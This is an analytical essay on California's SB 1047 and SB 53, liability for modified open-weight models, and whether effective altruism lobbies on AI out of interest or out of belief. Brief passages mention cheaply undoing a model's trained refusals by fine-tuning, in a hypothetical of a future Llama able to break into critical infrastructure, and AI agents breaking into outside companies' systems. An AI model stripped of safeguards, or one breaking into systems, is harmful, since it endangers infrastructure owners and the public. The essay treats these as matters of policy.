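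A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter for each token. About two are for producing a prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For Smaug's base model this gives:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 1.3% of the bill's threshold, and Abacus.AI's own fine-tuning would have added very little. Even if the base model had been a covered model, Abacus.AI would have become a "developer" only if its fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million and used over 20 times the compute that went into training Qwen-72B.

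Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was among the largest open-weight models of its time. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is also below the threshold, at 38% of it. The bill would not have applied to either model, and anyone could have kept modifying them. The prediction that it would kill open-source AI was wrong about every open model that then existed.

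However, the margin was shrinking quickly. In June the Assembly committee had described the threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. A month later Llama 3.1 was within a factor of three of it. Calvin expected models above the threshold to appear in 2025. Meta's next large model could well have been among them, so the opponents' case is stronger for future open models than for existing ones.

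That case is about incentives. Few small companies can train a large model, so they build on ones that Meta or Alibaba gives away. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified copies caused a catastrophe. A lab that publishes its model's parameters cannot monitor how people use the model or cut off abusers, as a closed lab can, and others can cheaply remove its safeguards. Meta earns little directly from a start-up that downloads Llama, so even a modest legal risk might persuade it to stop releasing its best models. Reddy's company would then lose a useful source of models, even though the bill would not apply to it.

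The Assembly committee otherwise praised the bill, but noted that it would make the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original training compute. The committee wrote of guaranteeing these copies' safety, "It is not clear that this is possible." OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly and still have little idea how it would behave after someone had spent a few dollars fine-tuning it.

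The August amendments answered some of this by making clear that a developer was responsible only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". This weakens Chau's comparison with a carmaker whose customer mounts a machine gun on a car, since the carmaker contributes nothing to the gun. Another August change went against developers, as Wiener narrowed the bill's existing exemption for harm from publicly accessible information to cover only information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin's own example is harder for opponents to answer. In it, Meta finds that a future Llama can easily break into critical infrastructure, trains it to refuse, and releases it knowing that anyone can cheaply undo the refusals. Calvin thinks that Meta should bear some responsibility for what follows, and that it might be liable under existing negligence law.

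He is persuasive about that case, but most releases would be less clear-cut. Nobody could know in advance how much testing was enough, because courts would decide after a disaster what counted as reasonable. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that companies would have no liability if the risks turned out not to be real. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that companies would still pay for compliance and might change their behaviour. Calvin put the cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of training costs, which large developers could afford. The loss from releases that never happened would be much harder to measure. The bill would probably have made Meta more hesitant to release its strongest open models while leaving the great majority of open-source work untouched.

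### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions neither effective altruism nor open-source models. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

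Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely opposed SB 1047 for regulating too few models, and suspects that Newsom was repaying donors such as the investor Ron Conway. The blog has no direct evidence for this. It is also too quick to dismiss the veto message, because the Chamber of Commerce had argued in June that the state should regulate risky uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Regulating uses works reasonably well for hiring or lending software but does little about a terrorist with a modified model, the sort of case SB 1047 was meant to address.

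Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Economic Security Project (2025) says the law followed recommendations from an expert group he had set up after the veto. It kept the 10^26 threshold, although he had complained about judging models by size, and put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also kept the requirement to publish safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. Developers must still report serious incidents, but they normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent.

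SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks for computing clusters. Fines are at most $1 million per violation. A 2025 draft required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Most importantly for open models, SB 53 gives developers no general duty to prevent harm from copies that others have modified. It mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and follow them, which is about as easy for an open developer as for a closed one.

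The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the newer Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, although Calvin now works for Encode. The bill passed the Assembly 45 to 7, with support from some AI companies. Encode has since helped pass an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires the outside audits California left out.

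## Is effective altruism a self-interested lobby or an ideological one?

Critics often accuse effective altruists both of stoking fear of AI to enrich themselves and of believing in the danger so fervently that they would cripple an industry to prevent it. The first charge describes a self-interested lobby, which seeks rules that enrich its members, while the second describes an ideological lobby, which seeks rules its members believe in even if those rules hurt them.

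Much of the usual evidence fits either kind of lobby, since both might fund think tanks, place allies in government and back a law that made open models riskier to release. The difference would show when a rule cut the members' own profits. Self-interested members would fight it, while believers would accept the loss. Self-interested members would also support a rule that hurt their rivals without making anyone safer, which believers would see as pointless.

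### The movement's money in Anthropic

The self-interest charge depends mostly on Anthropic, where people linked to the movement have the most to gain. Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's large donors, led the company's first funding round of $124 million in 2021, according to Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in 2022, but its bankruptcy estate later sold those shares to repay creditors.

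Personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and the movement predate the company. Shultz, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, traces chief executive Dario Amodei's involvement to 2008, through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. In 2010 Amodei wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a tuberculosis charity or to one that vaccinated African children. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, later married Karnofsky, and the couple's wedding website described both as "excited about effective altruism". Both Amodeis reject the label. Dario said in 2023 that he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Daniela called it "a bit of an outdated term" in 2025. They may well not consider themselves members, but the company's links to the movement are hard to deny.

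Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 showed how much money these links involve. Pollard (2026) reports a record valuation of $1.5 trillion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this generosity comes at a cost to the other shareholders.

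Most of the money has been promised but not yet given. TechCrunch estimates that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could send $156 billion to charity, but *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the total depends on a share price that fell 13% on its second day. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In October, Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money (*Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, EconoTimes, 2026).

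People who give away four-fifths of their fortune are poor examples of greed, even if they remain billionaires. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have gone further. Their spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

Giving the shares away doesn't remove the interest, however. Charities that expect to be funded by Anthropic stock will have more money if the company does well, and some of them may lobby on AI. The founders' pledge is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014, so even a tenth of it would greatly increase the movement's budget. People who rely on that money could easily come to confuse Anthropic's success with humanity's, even if none of them got richer. This version of the self-interest charge is more plausible than the charge of personal greed,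 though nobody yet knows how much of the money will go to AI policy. Pollard reports that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Its most striking example is that Manifund, a funding body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted for her part in the FTX fraud. A field that pays people to work on AI risk will tend to keep those who worry about it, just as cancer research tends to keep people who worry about cancer. This tendency is little help in predicting which laws people in the field will support.

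### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means that an interested party shapes rules to serve itself and not the public. Applied to AI safety, the argument runs as follows:

1. Safety rules require tests, audits and paperwork, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. A $10 million bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.
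3. Small companies, and developers who give their models away, therefore drop out or never start.
4. The remaining companies face less competition and can charge more.
5. Anthropic is one of those companies, so people with a stake in it profit from rules that they promote as safety measures.

Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) made a version of this charge in response to Politico's report on the Horizon fellows. It called Open Philanthropy's programme charity in name only and said its agenda was meant to protect the profits of established AI companies and their investors.

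The economic argument is sound, and some industries have done this, but it fits the AI bills badly. SB 1047 and SB 53 targeted the largest developers, and such rules bind Anthropic but not the small company in step 2. A lobby trying to protect Anthropic from start-ups would have asked for the reverse. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which they probably would not have done if they had expected to profit from it.

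The argument works better for open-weight models. ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile of Amodei in The Information, notes that open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones, and that critics accuse him of exaggerating their dangers. If fear of liability stopped Meta from releasing its strongest models, Anthropic would have one fewer free competitor, even though the same law applied to both companies. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so a rule requiring such tests would cost it less than it would cost its rivals, and Anthropic could gain from the rule even if it had to do more work itself.

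Support for such a rule doesn't prove that motive, because someone who sincerely feared releases that nobody can undo would want the same rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, with the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. On this view, both charges could be true of different people in the same coalition.

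Actions that go against a person's own interests are better evidence of motive. According to the profile, Amodei refused a director's suggestion that Anthropic advertise the benefits of AI in areas such as drug discovery. Some investors complained that he ignored experienced advice even during the company's conflict with the Pentagon, and one said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, discusses Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in alarm two months before his equity vested. Goertzel, an AI researcher, considers the resignation part of an organised media campaign, but concedes that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt".

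Coxon gave up his own money, which a self-interested lobbyist would not do. Amodei's case is less clear. Anthropic reached a $1.5 trillion valuation after years of warning that AI might be catastrophic, so the warnings can't have hurt it much.

### How belief leads to restrictive law

The ideological charge begins with the movement's impartiality. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay, describes its adherents as believing that every sentient being, in any place or time, has the same moral claim on everyone else. Now suppose that a law would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected benefit is:

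0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 lives

That is more than twice the 340,000 lives that GiveWell credits to the donations it has directed. The sum leaves out future generations, whom longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would also count. Berkey, the academic profiled in 34th Street, says that from this perspective global poverty becomes "a rounding error".

If one careless developer could cause the disaster, funding research at a careful lab isn't enough, and only a law that binds every developer will do. A donor who accepts the calculation will support such a law and consider delayed products or a few failed start-ups minor by comparison.

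The dispute should be about the figure of one in ten thousand rather than the donors' sincerity. That figure is the weak point of the argument because nobody can measure it. The benefit is zero if the law does nothing, and could be negative if the law lets less careful developers abroad take the lead. With a large enough guess, the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction. But someone who rejects the law is also guessing, and needs to be confident that the real figure is much smaller.

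Sincerity has drawbacks as well as advantages in a lobby. A company that lobbies for profit will usually bargain, and it stops when the rules start to cost more than they bring in, but believers have no such stopping point. Still, believers can be persuaded by evidence, at least in principle, and they don't need the public to lose, so on balance they seem preferable. However, they aren't always candid. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, an insider's defence of the movement, Olvera (2026) suggests that many of the loudest pessimists privately see a smaller chance of extinction but "convey certainty to spur action". Olvera bases this on personal conversations. If Olvera is right, legislators are hearing exaggerated testimony from people who mean well.

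Good motives don't make a lobby accountable. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) criticised the movement for concentrating decisions among a small set of technocrats. It described Carrick Flynn, who had voted in two of the previous 30 elections and ran for Congress in Oregon with $11 million in support from a committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. Voters rejected Flynn, but legislators writing technical rules have less protection because they depend on whoever can explain the technology to them. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects that talking about AI in these technical terms avoids democratic questions and trade-offs that are not technical.

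Other philanthropists fund advocacy too. Ford Foundation money supported the network behind one of SB 1047's other sponsors, and few people call Ford a conspiracy. Scharpf (2026) writes in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that cost-effective giving is older than effective altruism. The movement is more distinctive in how it justifies its choices. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to that justification.

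Those claims are most convincing where someone can check the results. Olvera credits the movement with helping to ban pesticides that people often use for suicide, and says bans in Sri Lanka cut suicides by about 70%. Donors backed these restrictive laws too, but anyone can look up the number of deaths, while nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a law prevented. Some AI safety donors have also held shares in a company that the law would regulate, which is a good reason to expect fuller disclosure from them than from a typical foundation.

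### What an argument from interest can show

Knowing who funded the campaign for a policy does not show that the policy is bad. Serious AI incidents would still happen even if a donor had corrupt motives, so whether a duty to report them is a good idea does not depend on who paid for the campaign.

Bindu Reddy has a financial interest too. Cheap open models lower costs at her company, Abacus.AI, and give it more bargaining power with suppliers of closed models. When she plays down the danger of open models, she is defending something her business uses. But a financial stake isn't enough to discredit her opinion or Anthropic's. Her argument about dependence on a few suppliers can be checked without knowing anything about her company.

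Self-interest matters more when people ask others to take their word for something. Outsiders usually can't repeat a lab's tests on an unreleased model. If Anthropic reports that such a model is dangerous and that rivals should therefore face limits, readers can reasonably discount the report somewhat until an independent group has examined the model. The same applies when a company reports that its open model is safe. Knowing a company's interests can also help legislators identify clauses that need a closer reading, such as those on thresholds, exemptions and liability for modified copies, but it cannot show that the risk is imaginary.

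### The Trump administration's campaign

In 2026, criticism of effective altruism became something close to government policy. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had contributed to this shift. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had caused public distrust of AI.

The campaign began in mid-September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and several industry leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the ideology "pretty dystopian", while Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth joined in, and Gold (2026) describes the administration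 in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo against the movement then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and called the Amodeis' connections "The Anthropic knot". No evidence links Reddy to the memo or to the campaign.

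The memo's main charge is ideological. It has some basis, since the movement does count foreigners and animals in its calculations, but it is a much weaker explanation of the alarm about AI. Those calling for a slowdown included Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whom two directors with ties to the movement had helped to fire. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most of them have presumably never read any effective altruist writing. Forlini also notes that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market, so it had an interest of its own.

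The attacks also mattered in practice because the government and the companies were deciding who should test advanced models. One candidate was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models and had investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics singled out people at METR for ties both to effective altruism and to the companies whose models they would test. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

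The two complaints about METR imply opposite biases, since a believer in AI catastrophe might exaggerate what went wrong and someone with family on OpenAI's board might play it down. The family tie is an ordinary conflict of interest and worth taking seriously. But a company that assesses its own work has a far larger conflict, and the White House preferred to let the industry police itself.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, answered the administration in October. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, points to $1.4 billion directed to effective charities. Olvera makes a similar case at more length, citing malaria nets, cheaper housing and cleaner paint, and argues that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority. Olvera writes that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone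 are one group within AI safety, and that many who now join the field do so because of AI and have no interest in effective altruism.

This answers the memo well but the narrower complaint about lobbying poorly. Malaria nets have no bearing on whether an AI bill is wise, and the funder that pays for many of them also pays for much of AI safety. *The Economist* was more ambivalent. Singer quotes its October cover, which called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea", while Shultz quotes its description of a movement given to "complex, even bizarre, moral calculations".

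Émile Torres, a philosopher who has criticised the movement for years, opposes it on different grounds from the administration. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls it "a dangerous cult" and concentrates on its leaders' conduct: their promotion of Bankman-Fried, a $10 million budget to publicise a book by the co-founder William MacAskill, and the purchase of an $18.5 million country house by an organisation that preached careful giving. These complaints do not depend on whether AI rules should be strict or loose. Torres also fears that Anthropic's listing will bring the movement billions of dollars, and many of the nonprofits that Pollard interviewed are preparing for that money.
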